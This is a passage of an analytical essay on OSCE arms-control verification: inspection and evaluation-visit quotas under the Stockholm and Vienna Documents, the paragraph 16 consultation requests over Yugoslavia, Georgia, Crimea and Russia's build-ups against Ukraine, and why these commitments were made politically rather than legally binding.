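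Inspectors may inspect the forces of any participating State in the area they visit, and the inspection counts against the quota of the country where the area lies. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had troops in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Under the combined quotas of those four countries and the Soviet Union, Western and neutral states could have inspected Soviet forces up to fifteen times a year, for 720 hours in all. Soviet inspectors could likewise inspect American forces in West Germany.

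### Allies and the quota

A government could exploit the limit of three inspections a year by asking three allies to inspect it in January and then telling its adversaries that its quota was full until the following year.

The negotiators anticipated this. In a statement by the conference chairman annexed to the Stockholm Document, the participating States recall their right to belong to alliances or to be neutral, and undertake not to use these rights to "circumvent the purposes of the system of inspection". The statement specifically mentions the limit of three. The details were to follow in interpretative statements in the conference journal.

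The wording of the understanding is diplomatic and does not forbid an ally's visit. SIPRI (1988), the Stockholm peace research institute, nevertheless summarised it as a flat rule that members of the same alliance may not inspect each other. That is the simplest way to apply it, because it would be hard to prove that an ally had inspected to use up the quota. The understanding is less helpful against friendly states that have no alliance, or against an ally that says it has a genuine doubt.

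It also lets allies divide up their inspections of other countries. The 16 members of NATO could agree which three would visit the Soviet Union, and when. This would keep NATO from wasting visits, but a neutral country such as Finland or Sweden might find no inspections left when it wanted one.

### Near Minsk, August 1987

In August 1987, less than a year after the Stockholm conference ended, the United States carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil, visiting Soviet forces near Minsk, in what is now Belarus. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union had never before signed an international agreement that allowed on-site challenge inspections of military activity.

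Under the Stockholm Document, the United States had to state that it doubted Soviet compliance and give its reasons when it requested an inspection. The Soviet Union had to agree within 24 hours, even if it thought the reasons absurd, and admit the inspectors within another 12. Up to four Americans could then spend at most 48 hours in the area with Soviet escorts, and the United States had to send a report to the other 34 participating states.

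The visit also used up the American right to inspect Soviet territory in 1987. Other states could still make two inspections there that year. To inspect Soviet troops again before January, the United States would have had to do so in the territory of a Soviet ally, such as East Germany.

In September, Britain inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise in East Germany. The inspection counted against East Germany's quota, so it did not reduce the number of inspections the Soviet Union still had to accept.

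The following summer, ADN's *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988), a dispatch from the East German news agency, reported that four West German officers had inspected Soviet and East German forces in East Germany from 12 to 14 August 1988. The team was the largest the rules permit, and the stay was about the longest. The places mentioned include Teupitz, south of Berlin, and Grossenhain, near Dresden, which are about 90 kilometres apart. Four people cannot watch an area of that size continuously, but they can check whether a large force is where a satellite picture or a notice shows it to be.

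Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, concluded from the reports on 18 inspections that governments had wanted to apply the rules as agreed. He also mentioned rumours that some inspections were not always carried out in the spirit of the agreement. Rumours are weak evidence, but the reports are somewhat weak too, because a government may leave minor friction out of a document that every other participating State will read.

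SIPRI thought the Stockholm measures had worked well in 1987, but described them as "fair weather" measures that put tolerable limits on armies with no plans to attack. It suggested judging future measures partly by whether they could disrupt an attack after it had begun. An inspection could hardly do that, because an attacking army would already be on the move by the time a team arrived, up to 36 hours after the request.

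### Evaluation visits

Soldiers and tanks spend most of the year in barracks, which inspectors may not enter. This became a problem in 1990, when states began to report how many soldiers and heavy weapons each of their units had. Nobody can confirm from a public road how many tanks a regiment keeps in its sheds. The Vienna Document 1990 therefore introduced evaluation visits, which differ from inspections in nearly every detail. These are the rules for both in the 1994 version:

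| | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | An area that the inspecting state chooses | A unit or formation that the host has reported |
| Notice | Entry within 36 hours of the request | Five days |
| Reply | Within 24 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Length | Up to 48 hours | One working day, up to 12 hours |
| Team | Up to four inspectors | Up to two members, with an interpreter if needed |
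| Yearly quota | Three, regardless of the size of the forces | One for every 60 reported units or part of 60, at most fifteen |

The commanding officer or a deputy starts the visit by briefing the visitors on personnel and major weapons. If the visitors have chosen a unit, such as a brigade or regiment, the host must then let them see its personnel and weapons in their normal locations. If they have chosen a larger formation, such as a division, the host can choose whether to show them the division's own personnel and weapons, and the regiments under it are not part of the visit. Visitors who want to count tanks therefore have better access if they choose a brigade or regiment.

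As with inspections, escorts accompany the visitors, who have diplomatic immunity but no right to see sensitive points or equipment. At first, visitors could bring only binoculars and dictaphones. The CSCE's 1994 text also allowed maps and photo and video cameras. The visitors report to all participating States.

Five days' notice of an evaluation visit gives a commander time to move surplus tanks to another garrison and bring them back afterwards. Evaluation visits are therefore a better check on careless reporting than on deliberate fraud. They also cannot catch the simplest fraud, leaving a brigade out of the yearly report, because only reported units are open to a visit. A government that suspected such an omission would have to look for the brigade by satellite, or request an inspection of the area and hope to find the brigade outside its barracks.

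#### A state with 200 units

Each year, a state must accept one evaluation visit for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60. A state that reports 200 units must therefore accept four visits, three for the first 180 units and one for the remaining 20.

No state may use more than a fifth of another's quota. A fifth of four visits is less than one, so a special rule lets each state make a single visit when the quota is below five. The four visits must therefore come from four different states. Countries with larger armies have to accept more:

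| Units reported | Visits a year | Most visits by one state |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 61 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 |
| 600 | 10 | 2 |
| 841 or more | 15 | 3 |

The quota reaches its ceiling of fifteen visits at 841 units. A state with 1,800 units therefore accepts as many visits as one with 900, and foreign officers see half as large a share of its army.

Four visits a year reach at most four of the 200 units, or 2 per cent, so seeing them all would take 50 years. A small sample can still detect large-scale cheating. If half the reports were false and the visitors chose units at random, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one visit went to a falsely reported unit. If only 20 reports were false, the chance would fall to about 35 per cent. Visitors might improve these odds by using intelligence to choose the units, but the host's five days to prepare would reduce the chance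 that they noticed anything wrong.

If a state stations some of its units abroad, its quota of visits is split in proportion to the number of units in each country. If 50 of the 200 units are in an allied country, one of the four visits in the quota can take place there.

#### Units that are busy or away

A host may decline a visit if the unit is in its barracks but unavailable. It has to explain why and say how many days the unit will be unavailable. It can decline on these grounds up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total. These refusals don't use up the quota, so the visiting state can ask for another unit or try again later. But the allowance is generous for a state with 200 units, which has to accept only four visits a year but can decline five.

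If the unit is away from its barracks, the host has to say why and for how long. The host may offer a visit to the unit's current location. If it doesn't, the visitors may still go to the empty barracks or cancel the visit. Even without a visit, a government that learns a brigade near its border will be away for two months has a good reason to inspect the area where the brigade might be.

No unit has to receive more than two evaluation visits a year, or more than one from the same state. A country never has to accept two visits at once.

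### A quota that runs out in spring

Inspections are first come, first served, and the quota resets each January. If three governments inspect a country by the end of March, it can refuse all further requests for the rest of the year. The large Russian exercises described earlier take place in September, when the quota may already be used up. The host may voluntarily accept a fourth inspection, but is unlikely to do so if it has something to hide.

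Since 1994, a state that has accepted its third inspection of the year has had to tell all the others. Nobody can demand another inspection in that country until the new year, so the announcement saves other governments from sending pointless requests.

It would be best to save at least one visit in the quota for a suspicious event late in the year, but no single government can arrange this. If it waits until September, three others may already have used up the quota. If it inspects in February to be sure of a visit, it cannot return when the exercise starts. The limit of one visit per state, which stops any government from taking the whole quota, also stops it from keeping part of the quota in reserve.

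The 1994 decision to stop requiring reasons for inspections probably made the problem worse. When a state had to declare a doubt, it had some incentive to wait until it had one. Routine inspections cause less diplomatic friction, which makes it easier for governments to use them up in uneventful weeks. But they also train inspectors and get armies used to receiving them, so the change was not obviously a mistake.

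Evaluation visits can run out in the same way. The 1994 rules require visits to take place one at a time but set no monthly limit, so a country with a quota of four could receive all four in a single week in January.

### Force majeure

The Stockholm Document has a single sentence about force majeure, meaning events beyond a state's control, such as a severe storm or an epidemic. If force majeure makes an inspection impossible, the inspection "will not be counted". The same sentence appears in the Vienna Documents of 1990, 1992 and 1994, which also have a matching rule for evaluation visits.

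The force majeure clause protects the inspecting state by letting it ask again without losing its visit. It was not written to let the host refuse a request. The paragraph that requires the host to accept requests allows exceptions for the two quotas and does not mention force majeure. On a strict reading, the host must therefore accept a request even during a snowstorm that may prevent the team from arriving.

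A host can interpret the clause broadly. None of these four texts defines force majeure, requires proof of it or sets a new date for the visit, and the host will usually decide whether a road is impassable or a district unsafe. If it invokes force majeure to postpone an inspection of a ten-day exercise, the right to ask again in a month is of little use, because the exercise will be over. If it postpones a visit in late December, the inspecting state could lose the visit, because the quota expires at the end of the year.

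A host that relied on the clause too often would attract suspicion, because every government receives a copy of its replies. That suspicion would matter to a state that wants others to trust it, but much less to one about to invade a neighbour.

### Proposals for larger quotas and mixed teams

The limit of three inspections a year has not changed since 1986, although governments tried to raise it during the revision talks of 2010 and 2011. According to the OSCE's article on the Vienna Document 2011, about eighteen proposals were still before the Forum for Security Co-operation after the new version came out, including proposals for larger inspection quotas and international inspection teams.

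The main pressure for larger quotas came from Russia's decision in December 2007 to suspend its implementation of the CFE Treaty, including the treaty's inspections on Russian territory. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012), by von Arx, who co-ordinated the revision talks, reports that some delegations saw the proposals for more inspections and evaluation visits as a remedy for that suspension. This helps to explain Russia's lack of enthusiasm, because larger quotas would have restored, through the Vienna Document, part of the scrutiny that Russia had just ended.

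Von Arx reports that in spring 2011 Russia no longer favoured an immediate, substantial revision and wanted to leave the bigger changes until the future of the CFE Treaty was clearer. It did not want new commitments while it was reforming its armed forces, and it said that it had lost much of its arms control expertise over the previous decade. Several delegations told the Forum that tight budgets and staff shortages would affect the revision. Larger quotas would add to the work of host countries in particular.

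Mixed teams were more popular, and von Arx thought they might be a key to consensus. They have existed in a modest form since 1992. An inspecting state can invite others to join its team, as long as it leads the team and supplies at least as many inspectors as any guest. The inspection counts only against the leading state's right to visit. With one inspector from each of four states, three inspections could give officers from twelve countries a first-hand view in a single year. The total inspection time would still be 144 hours, but there would be less competition for places, and a report would be harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda.

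Two further proposals were for special OSCE inspections in a crisis, carried out on behalf of the organisation. According to the OSCE, the open questions were the inspectors' mandate and who would decide to send them. The second question is harder because, if the decision required consensus, the state under suspicion could block it. Under the existing rules, a single government can start an inspection without anyone else's approval.

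The changes states adopted in 2011 were much smaller. They agreed on a list of topics for commanders to cover when briefing visitors, and on easier procedures for some visits. Hungary, Belarus, Ukraine and Poland, which disagreed about other parts of the inspection rules, had within three months prepared joint proposals on briefings and on the start of inspections. Digital cameras were harder to agree on. Most states had been using them for years, and the Forum's chair had issued a statement about them in 2003, but in July 2011 von Arx wrote that at least one participating State still could not accept a decision to allow them.

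## Demanding an explanation of unusual military activity

A worried government can still demand an explanation when a neighbour's inspection quota has run out or its announced exercise is just too small to require observers. Since 1990 the Vienna Document has allowed any participating State to question another about unusual and unscheduled activities of its forces that are militarily significant and take place outside their normal peacetime locations. The procedure was in paragraph 17 of the 1990 version and is now in paragraph 16.

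Both Cold War alliances had proposed something similar. Vetschera (2002) reports in *Ten Years of the Conflict Prevention Centre* that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary proposed a centre for preventing surprise attack in March 1989, and that the Western group proposed a "mechanism for discussion of unusual activities of a military nature" in May 1990. The participating States adopted the procedure that November and founded a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna to host the meetings. The centre opened in March 1991, three months before the first case. It had a staff of seven, and the duty officer carried a mobile telephone so that governments could always reach someone.

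### Six days from request to conference

The worried government sends its questions to the other government, which must reply within 48 hours. All the other participating States receive copies of both messages. If the first government is not satisfied with the reply, it can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. The meeting is led by the OSCE's chair, a post held by a different country's foreign minister each year, or by the chair's representative. Each side may invite other interested states, and the chair sends a report to every participating State.

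Either government can then call for a meeting of all participating States, again within 48 hours. The Forum for Security Co-operation and the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular political body, hold the meeting jointly. According to the OSCE (2008), they assess the situation and may recommend ways to stabilise it and halt the activities causing concern. They cannot order anything, and because both decide by consensus, the government under suspicion can block even a formal recommendation.

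If everyone uses all the time allowed, the procedure takes six days. The troops do not have to stop moving in the meantime.

A single government can start the procedure and take it to the last stage. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Dunay (2001) contrasts this with the Berlin mechanism, a related procedure for political emergencies, which requires twelve other states to support a request for a meeting. He also notes that the Vienna Document does not settle whether the two governments must meet separately before a full meeting. In practice the requesting government chooses, but one that goes straight to a full meeting has no smaller step left to take if the troops move again.

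Unlike the rules on exercises, paragraph 16 has no threshold in troops or tanks. Dunay writes that the drafters kept the wording vague so that no significant activity would fall outside it. But the vagueness also lets a government that receives a request answer that nothing unusual is going on. The Stockholm negotiators had foreseen a similar objection to inspections, and ruled that a dispute over the reasons for an inspection could not delay it. That solution doesn't work for explanations, because they have to come from the government under suspicion, whereas inspectors can look for themselves.

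The procedure also includes no sanctions. Dunay thinks this reflects an assumption in 1990 that if conflict broke out in Europe, no government would have planned it with lasting ill intent. A government that had blundered into a crisis might well respond to international attention. But he warned in 2001 that neither publicity nor any other soft measure would influence leaders who had "a premeditated agenda" to break the rules.

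### The first requests, 1991 to 2008

Governments made seven requests in the first eighteen years, two of them by Russia on the same day:

| Request | From | To | Reply | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1991 | Austria and Italy | Yugoslavia | Yes | All states, 1 July |
| 26 August 1991 | Hungary | Yugoslavia | Yes | Bilateral, 1 September |
| 8 April 1992 | Yugoslavia | Hungary | Yes | None |
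| April 1999 | Belarus | United States and six others | From six of the seven | None under the procedure |
| 28 May 2008 | Georgia | Russia | Yes | Bilateral, 4 June; all states, 11 June |
| 30 May 2008 | Russia (two requests) | Georgia | Yes | Bilateral, 4 June; all states, 11 June |

Austria and Italy asked Yugoslavia to explain its federal army's deployment near the Italian border and in Slovenia, which had just declared independence. Yugoslavia replied, Austria asked for a full meeting, and the meeting ended with a statement by its chairman. Two months later Hungary complained of Yugoslav flights over its territory and troop movements at the border. It preferred to talk to Yugoslavia alone, partly to keep a full meeting in reserve in case the flights continued. The European Community had also set a ceasefire deadline that had not yet passed, and a full meeting would have suggested that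 Hungary expected Yugoslavia to ignore it. The two countries agreed on a joint report.

These consultations did not end the fighting in Yugoslavia, which spread to Bosnia the next year. Vetschera, who represented the Conflict Prevention Centre at the Hungarian meeting, argues that they should not be judged by that. Both cases concerned violations of a neighbour's airspace, and he thinks the talks served their primary purpose by calming the situation at the borders. He is right about the purpose but gives no evidence that the talks calmed anything. The Yugoslav army was busy elsewhere and had little reason to fight Austria or Hungary.

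Western governments sometimes answered late too. When Belarus asked seven states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Britain, Italy and Macedonia missed the 48-hour deadline, according to Dunay, and Bosnia and Herzegovina never answered. Belarus made a statement to the other delegations instead of asking for a meeting.

The requests of 2008 followed the downing of a Georgian drone over Abkhazia, a region that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. Russia answered Georgia's request on time and made two of its own, about the drone flights and about alleged breaches of the 1994 ceasefire. Georgia answered both within two days. The two governments completed every stage of the procedure, and the other states commended them. Ackermann, in *OSCE Mechanisms and Procedures Related to Early Warning*, judges that preventive action that spring was effective, "at least at that time".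 Russia and Georgia were at war by August, so any effect lasted about two months. The episode shows that Russia once accepted the procedure as a normal way to deal with a neighbour's complaint, and found it useful for its own complaints.

### Observers at the Crimean checkpoints

Paragraph 18 of the Vienna Document offers a friendlier way to dispel concern, by encouraging a state to invite others to visit an area where military activity may be worrying them. The guests should include the states known to be worried, but no state can demand an invitation. The host decides how many people may come and where they go, and pays their costs within the country.

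No state issued an invitation under paragraph 18 until March 2014, when armed men without insignia were taking control of Crimea. The paragraph suits a government that wants to show its neighbours that its own troops are harmless, but Ukraine used it to invite witnesses to what it said were another country's troops on Ukrainian soil. It asked all participating States to send military representatives from 5 to 12 March, starting in Odessa. According to the OSCE (2014), eighteen states had agreed to send 35 people by 5 March, one day after the delegations discussed the request in Vienna. By 9 March, 56 people from 30 states were taking part. This was quicker than many inspections, and no quota applied.

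The visitors tried to enter Crimea three times. On 6 March they reached the Armyansk crossing. The OSCE's *Attempt to visit Crimea aborted at Armyansk crossing* (2014) records two checkpoints there, one manned by Ukrainian forces and the other by "unidentified military personnel". The next day an AFP reporter saw armed men stop their two buses at Chongar (Malay Mail, 2014). On 8 March they returned to Armyansk. The Moscow Times' *Shots Fired as OSCE Mission Refused Entry to Crimea* (2014) records warning shots but no injuries, and the group went back to the Ukrainian city of Kherson.

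According to the visitors' own report, which Reuters obtained and VOA published extracts from, someone at the roadblock fired a three-round burst less than five minutes after they arrived on 8 March. Guards aimed weapons towards the team and warned that they would shoot anyone who came closer. The visitors concluded that they "were not able to dispel concerns" about Russian military activity. But they had seen a good deal from the road, including a vehicle with number plates associated with Russia's Black Sea Fleet and, on an earlier attempt, more than 50 soldiers in Russian-pattern uniforms without identifying patches. They called this "significant evidence" consistent with the presence of Russian military personnel. Russia denied at the time that its troops were involved, but President Vladimir Putin abandoned that denial in April.

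The visitors did learn something, but not by the method that paragraph 18 describes, which depends on a host who controls the area. Ukraine no longer controlled Crimea. It extended the invitation to cover its south and east, where unarmed experts stayed until 20 March. On 21 March all 57 participating States, including Russia, agreed to send a separate and much larger civilian monitoring mission to Ukraine, but not to Crimea, which Russia had by then annexed.

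### Russian troops near the Ukrainian border, spring 2014

Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States all made paragraph 16 requests to Russia that spring, which led to full meetings on 7, 17 and 30 April, according to the OSCE (2014).

On 28 March the United States asked Russia what its forces near the Ukrainian border were doing and for how long, how strong they were, and which units they belonged to. Russia answered that the Vienna Document did not require it to provide information about these activities. It refused to attend consultations and called the American wish for them "anti-Russia". At the meeting of 7 April, US ambassador Baer replied in his speech *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine* (2014) that the forces were large enough to count under the ordinary reporting rules. He added that they did not need to be, because a government can ask about unusual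 activity of any kind or size. He addressed this second point to "those who have not been persuaded" by the first, so some of his colleagues were apparently undecided.

Ukraine's own request followed the timetable almost to the hour. The Delegation of Ukraine to the OSCE's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2014) gives the sequence:

- **24 April, 3 p.m.:** Ukraine asks for the purpose, place and end date of the Russian exercises, and for the number of troops and types of units. It also suggests that Russia host a paragraph 18 visit.
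- **26 April:** Russia replies that the exercises are too small to require notice or clarification, and declines to host a visit.
- **28 April:** Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Estonia meet. Russia stays away, on the ground that the chapter containing paragraph 16 does not apply.
- **30 April, 3 p.m.:** All participating States are due to meet. Russia stays away again.

On the day of its request, Ukraine told the other delegations what it knew of the Russian movements. One convoy, 8 to 10 kilometres from the border, had up to 250 armoured personnel carriers, two tanks and as many as a thousand troops. Two others had 50 carriers, six tanks and eight rocket launchers between them. Even combined, these forces were below the Vienna Document's thresholds for notification. Ukraine called its information incomplete, and the American estimate was evidently higher, but on Ukraine's figures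 Russia's claim about the thresholds was not absurd.

But that was a poor reason for refusing to explain. Baer was right that paragraph 16 has no threshold, and Russia's defence minister had publicly given the "acute situation" in south-eastern Ukraine as the reason for starting the exercises. Ukraine argued that this was an admission that they were unplanned. An unscheduled movement of combat units towards a neighbour in turmoil is close to a textbook case for the procedure.

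The full meeting produced no Russian explanation, and the fighting in eastern Ukraine grew into a war over the summer.

### April 2021

In early April 2021, Ukraine used the procedure again over a large Russian build-up along its border and in Crimea. According to Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Suspilne's *Russia refused to explain the increase in its troops*, Russia replied that it was not conducting any such activities. In 2014, by contrast, Russia had acknowledged exercises but said they were too small to count.

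Sweden, which chaired the OSCE that year, convened the first meeting on 10 April. Russia did not attend, and according to Mezha, the Lithuanian and American missions to the OSCE both announced its absence the same day. Sweden and Armenia, then chair of the Forum, jointly held the next meeting on 14 April, to which all participating States were invited. Ukrinform's *Escalation in eastern Ukraine* reports that participating States called on Russia to de-escalate and made recommendations. According to the Ukrainian ministry, Russia also boycotted wider talks.

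Later in April, Russia announced that the troops would return to their bases, but many of the troops or their equipment stayed near the border. Nothing connects Russia's decision to the meetings, which it had ignored.

### February 2022

The last requests before the full-scale invasion began with one to Belarus. On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked it for the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and aircraft sorties in its joint exercise with Russia. According to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*, Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, and Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient". Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reported the next day that the Baltic request had produced no result.

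Belarus was more forthcoming with Ukraine. On 14 February the two defence ministers agreed by telephone that each would visit an exercise in the other's country, which the Ukrainian minister called a positive signal. Ten days later Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus. Belarus had answered a request on time and then volunteered a conciliatory offer, but Ukraine learned nothing from either about the coming invasion.

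Ukraine sent its request to Russia on 11 February. It asked for details including the exact areas of activity, the end date, and the names, number and weapons of the units, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. On 13 February the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had "failed to respond" and asked for a meeting with Russia and all participating States within 48 hours.

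The Russian Foreign Ministry gives a different account. It says Russia could have ignored Ukraine's request, because the request called Crimea "temporarily occupied", but replied anyway that there was no unusual activity near Ukraine's borders. In the reply, Russia also accused Ukraine of massing forces near the Donbas region and shelling civilians there. In both accounts, Ukraine learned nothing about the Russian troops. The two can be reconciled, since Kyiv may not have counted a reply without the requested details as a response.

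On 14 February Russia said that it would not attend the consultations Ukraine wanted the next day or any full meeting after them, and warned that it opposed any decision at these meetings. The meeting of 15 February went ahead without Russia, chaired by Poland, which held the chair that year. At another full meeting, listed as the OSCE's *84th Special Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*, the three Baltic states spoke first and France spoke for the European Union. This meeting probably took place in the same weeks, since France held the EU presidency in the first half of 2022. Neither Russia nor Belarus is among the named speakers.

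Russia invaded nine days after the meeting of 15 February.

### What a refusal is worth

The procedure did not stop war in Yugoslavia, Georgia or Ukraine, so it is easy to conclude that it failed. Anthony counts the events of 2014 among the failures of Europe's instruments for conflict prevention. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025), which calls on governments to keep the Vienna Document, lists dependence on political will as a problem with the OSCE's tools in general.

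The procedure was meant for governments that had alarmed a neighbour without intending to attack. Its three 48-hour deadlines and right to hold meetings could not stop an army that did intend to. Its successes would be hard to see. A defence ministry with an innocent explanation will usually give it by telephone, or at one of the regular OSCE meetings, which did not yet exist in 1990. Formal requests are therefore mostly made when easier methods have failed or nobody expects them to work.

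The more favourable reading is that the procedure worked by exposing a government that would not explain itself. In April 2014 the *EU Statement on the Unusual Military Activities of the Russian Federation* (2014) described Ukraine's request as an opportunity for Russia to engage in a meaningful dialogue. Russia declined, but it could no longer claim that nobody had asked, and every other participating State knew the date and the stated reason. This may have mattered to the delegations that Baer was still trying to persuade, although there is little evidence on whether a refusal changed any government's mind.

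A refusal is much less useful as a warning of attack. Russia answered every question in 2008 and was at war two months later. It refused to explain in April 2021 but did not launch its full-scale invasion for another ten months. By February 2022 its refusals had become routine, so Ukraine could not tell from another one whether this build-up was different from the last. Governments learned far more from satellites and, in 2014, from the unarmed visitors at the Crimean roadblocks, who at least saw the soldiers and the number plates.

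The procedure's value therefore does lie in exposure, but that is a fairly small achievement. Paragraph 16 makes a refusal public within days, but any penalty depends on what other governments decide to do afterwards. A government already prepared to invade its neighbour has presumably planned for consequences worse than criticism in Vienna.

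## How a commitment without ratification took effect

Ukraine could not sue Russia for refusing to explain its troop movements, because the Vienna Document creates no obligation under international law. Governments deliberately gave up recourse to courts so that the measures could apply within weeks or months of being agreed.

### A promise that is not a treaty

Paragraph 101 of the Stockholm Document, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, states that the measures are "politically binding" and take effect on 1 January 1987. Paragraph 160 of the Vienna Document 2011 uses the same formula with a new date. This explicit wording is useful because a document's title does not decide whether it is a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its name. In 1994 the International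 Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one.

Other passages in the Stockholm Document also suggest that its commitments were not legal obligations. In paragraph 26 the states promise to fulfil their obligations under international law, and then "also stress" the importance of complying with their CSCE commitments, which they evidently regarded as separate. Paragraph 16 calls a breach of the duty to refrain from force "a violation of international law", but no paragraph describes a missing notification in those terms. The document also has no clause on ratification or withdrawal. The earlier Helsinki Final Act was more explicit. Its signatories recorded that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations, where member states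 must register their treaties. President Gerald Ford told Americans before he left for Helsinki that he was not going to sign a treaty.

Anthony Aust, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, wrote in *The Theory and Practice of Informal International Instruments* (1986) that lawyers who want to avoid creating a treaty use "will" instead of "shall" and leave out words such as "parties". The Stockholm negotiators mostly followed this practice, writing "participating States" and "will". Paragraph 101 does use the treaty phrase "come into force", but the words "politically binding" in the same sentence guard against reading it as a treaty.

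Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, gave the standard account of the duty that a nonbinding agreement creates in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), written with the Final Act in mind. Governments that make such a commitment intend to carry it out in good faith, and they instruct their officials accordingly. They also give each other a right to complain. Once a state has promised to announce its exercises, it can no longer tell a neighbour who asks about them that they are a purely internal matter. Paragraph 98 of the Stockholm Document turned this general point into a rule by entitling every state to "timely clarification" from any other about how it applies the measures.

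When a state breaks a political commitment, the wronged state cannot go to an international court over the breach itself. It also cannot use the breach to justify breaking one of its own legal obligations, although it sometimes may do so when another state violates a treaty. But it can refuse an inspection in return without legal justification, because its own duty to accept inspections is also only political. For the same reason, a government can leave without giving formal notice, whereas the CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice.

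### Why governments choose this form

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gives four motives: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the agreement easy to change, and to get it quickly. The last three fit the Stockholm and Vienna Documents well, but the first does not fit at all, because the documents are public. Paragraph 103 of the Stockholm text even requires every state to publish it and make it "known as widely as possible". The governments wanted the political weight of a solemn public promise and were avoiding only its legal consequences.

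Lipson also argues that informal agreements are less credible than treaties. A treaty is a more conspicuous promise, so breaking one does more damage to a government's reputation, which makes the government more likely to be believed when it signs. If he is right, a state that fears a surprise attack should want a treaty.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat legal character as a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly an agreement obliges states, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to others. Governments can weaken any of these to make an agreement easier to negotiate or to give up less sovereignty, which is a particular concern in matters of security. The Stockholm Document is precise, setting deadlines in hours and thresholds in numbers of battle tanks, but it binds states only politically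 and delegates nothing, since it has neither a court nor an inspectorate of its own.

Kal Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, thinks that "soft law" is a confused idea, because an agreement is either legally binding or not. He calls the first kind a contract and the second a pledge. He separates this choice from decisions about how much states must change their behaviour and how they will be monitored. He argues that governments that insist on a contract often accept weaker demands or weaker monitoring in exchange.

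The Stockholm Document's lack of legal force did not prevent serious monitoring, though one might have expected a government that would not bind itself in law to keep foreign officers out as well. The document is weaker evidence for Raustiala than it looks. It is a pledge with a strong system of inspection, but the INF Treaty, signed fifteen months later, was a contract with more intrusive inspections, so governments can have both legal force and strong inspection if they want them enough.

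The empirical work since then leaves the main question open. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff 1998) collects case studies in which non-binding commitments sometimes achieved more than treaties. In one, ministers of the countries around the North Sea agreed in 1987 to halve their discharges of several pollutants by 1995, and this political declaration led governments to act faster than the older conventions on the same sea had. But governments choose the form of an agreement knowing what they intend to do, so good compliance in a case like this may reflect their intentions rather than the form.

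The same problem affects the evidence for treaties. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Jana von Stein (2005) studied a legal commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments. She found that much of its apparent effect arose because the states that accepted it already differed from those that did not. Nobody has tested the same inspections on the same states under both a treaty and a political commitment. The closest substitute is the set of agreements European states made between 1986 and 2011, which at least allows a comparison of speed.

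### How much faster it was

| Agreement | Form | Adopted or signed | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Political | 22 September 1986 | 1 January 1987 | 101 days |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Almost 6 months |
| Vienna Document 1990 | Political | 17 November 1990 | 1 January 1991 | 45 days |
| CFE Treaty | Treaty | 19 November 1990 | 9 November 1992 | Almost 2 years |
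| Vienna Document 1992 | Political | 4 March 1992 | 1 May 1992 | 58 days |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
| Vienna Document 1994 | Political | 28 November 1994 | 1 January 1995 | 34 days |
| Vienna Document 1999 | Political | 16 November 1999 | 1 January 2000 | 46 days |
| Adapted CFE Treaty | Treaty | 19 November 1999 | Never | – |
| Vienna Document 2011 | Political | 30 November 2011 | 1 December 2011 | 1 day |

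The Vienna Document 1990 and the CFE Treaty offer the most instructive comparison. Talks on both began in Vienna in March 1989 and finished within two days of each other in November 1990. Unlike the document, the treaty needed ratification by every signatory, and the Soviet Union broke up before that was complete. Its successors had to divide the Soviet allowance of tanks and guns among themselves, which they did at Tashkent in May 1992. The parties began applying the whole treaty provisionally that July, and it formally entered into force in November. By then, the Vienna Document 1990 had taken effect and been replaced, and its replacement had been in effect for six months.

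In June 1991, Austria and Italy questioned Yugoslavia about its troop movements, using a Vienna Document 1990 procedure that had been in effect for less than six months. If the document had taken as long as the CFE Treaty to come into effect, the procedure would not have been available until after the war had spread to Bosnia.

The other treaties were held up by governments that did not want to ratify yet. The Open Skies Treaty needed twenty ratifications, including those of the states with the largest territories to fly over, and Russia and Belarus did not complete theirs until 2001. The Adapted CFE Treaty of 1999 would have replaced the limits for two blocs, one of which no longer existed, with limits for each country. All the parties had to ratify it. Russia did, but the NATO governments never did, because they insisted that Russia first withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as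 it had promised at the summit where they signed the treaty.

Legal form explains only part of the difference. The CFE Treaty obliged its parties to destroy thousands of weapons, and the Open Skies Treaty let foreign military aircraft fly over the whole of Russia and the United States, so legislatures had more to worry about. The INF Treaty shows that ratification can be quick when both governments want it. And if Russia was unwilling to accept Open Skies flights in the 1990s, it might not have honoured a political commitment to accept them, even if that commitment had taken effect on time. Ratification gives each reluctant state, or its legislature, a second opportunity to stop an agreement after its diplomats have accepted it. The political form removes that opportunity, but it doesn't make the state any less reluctant.

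### The first hundred days

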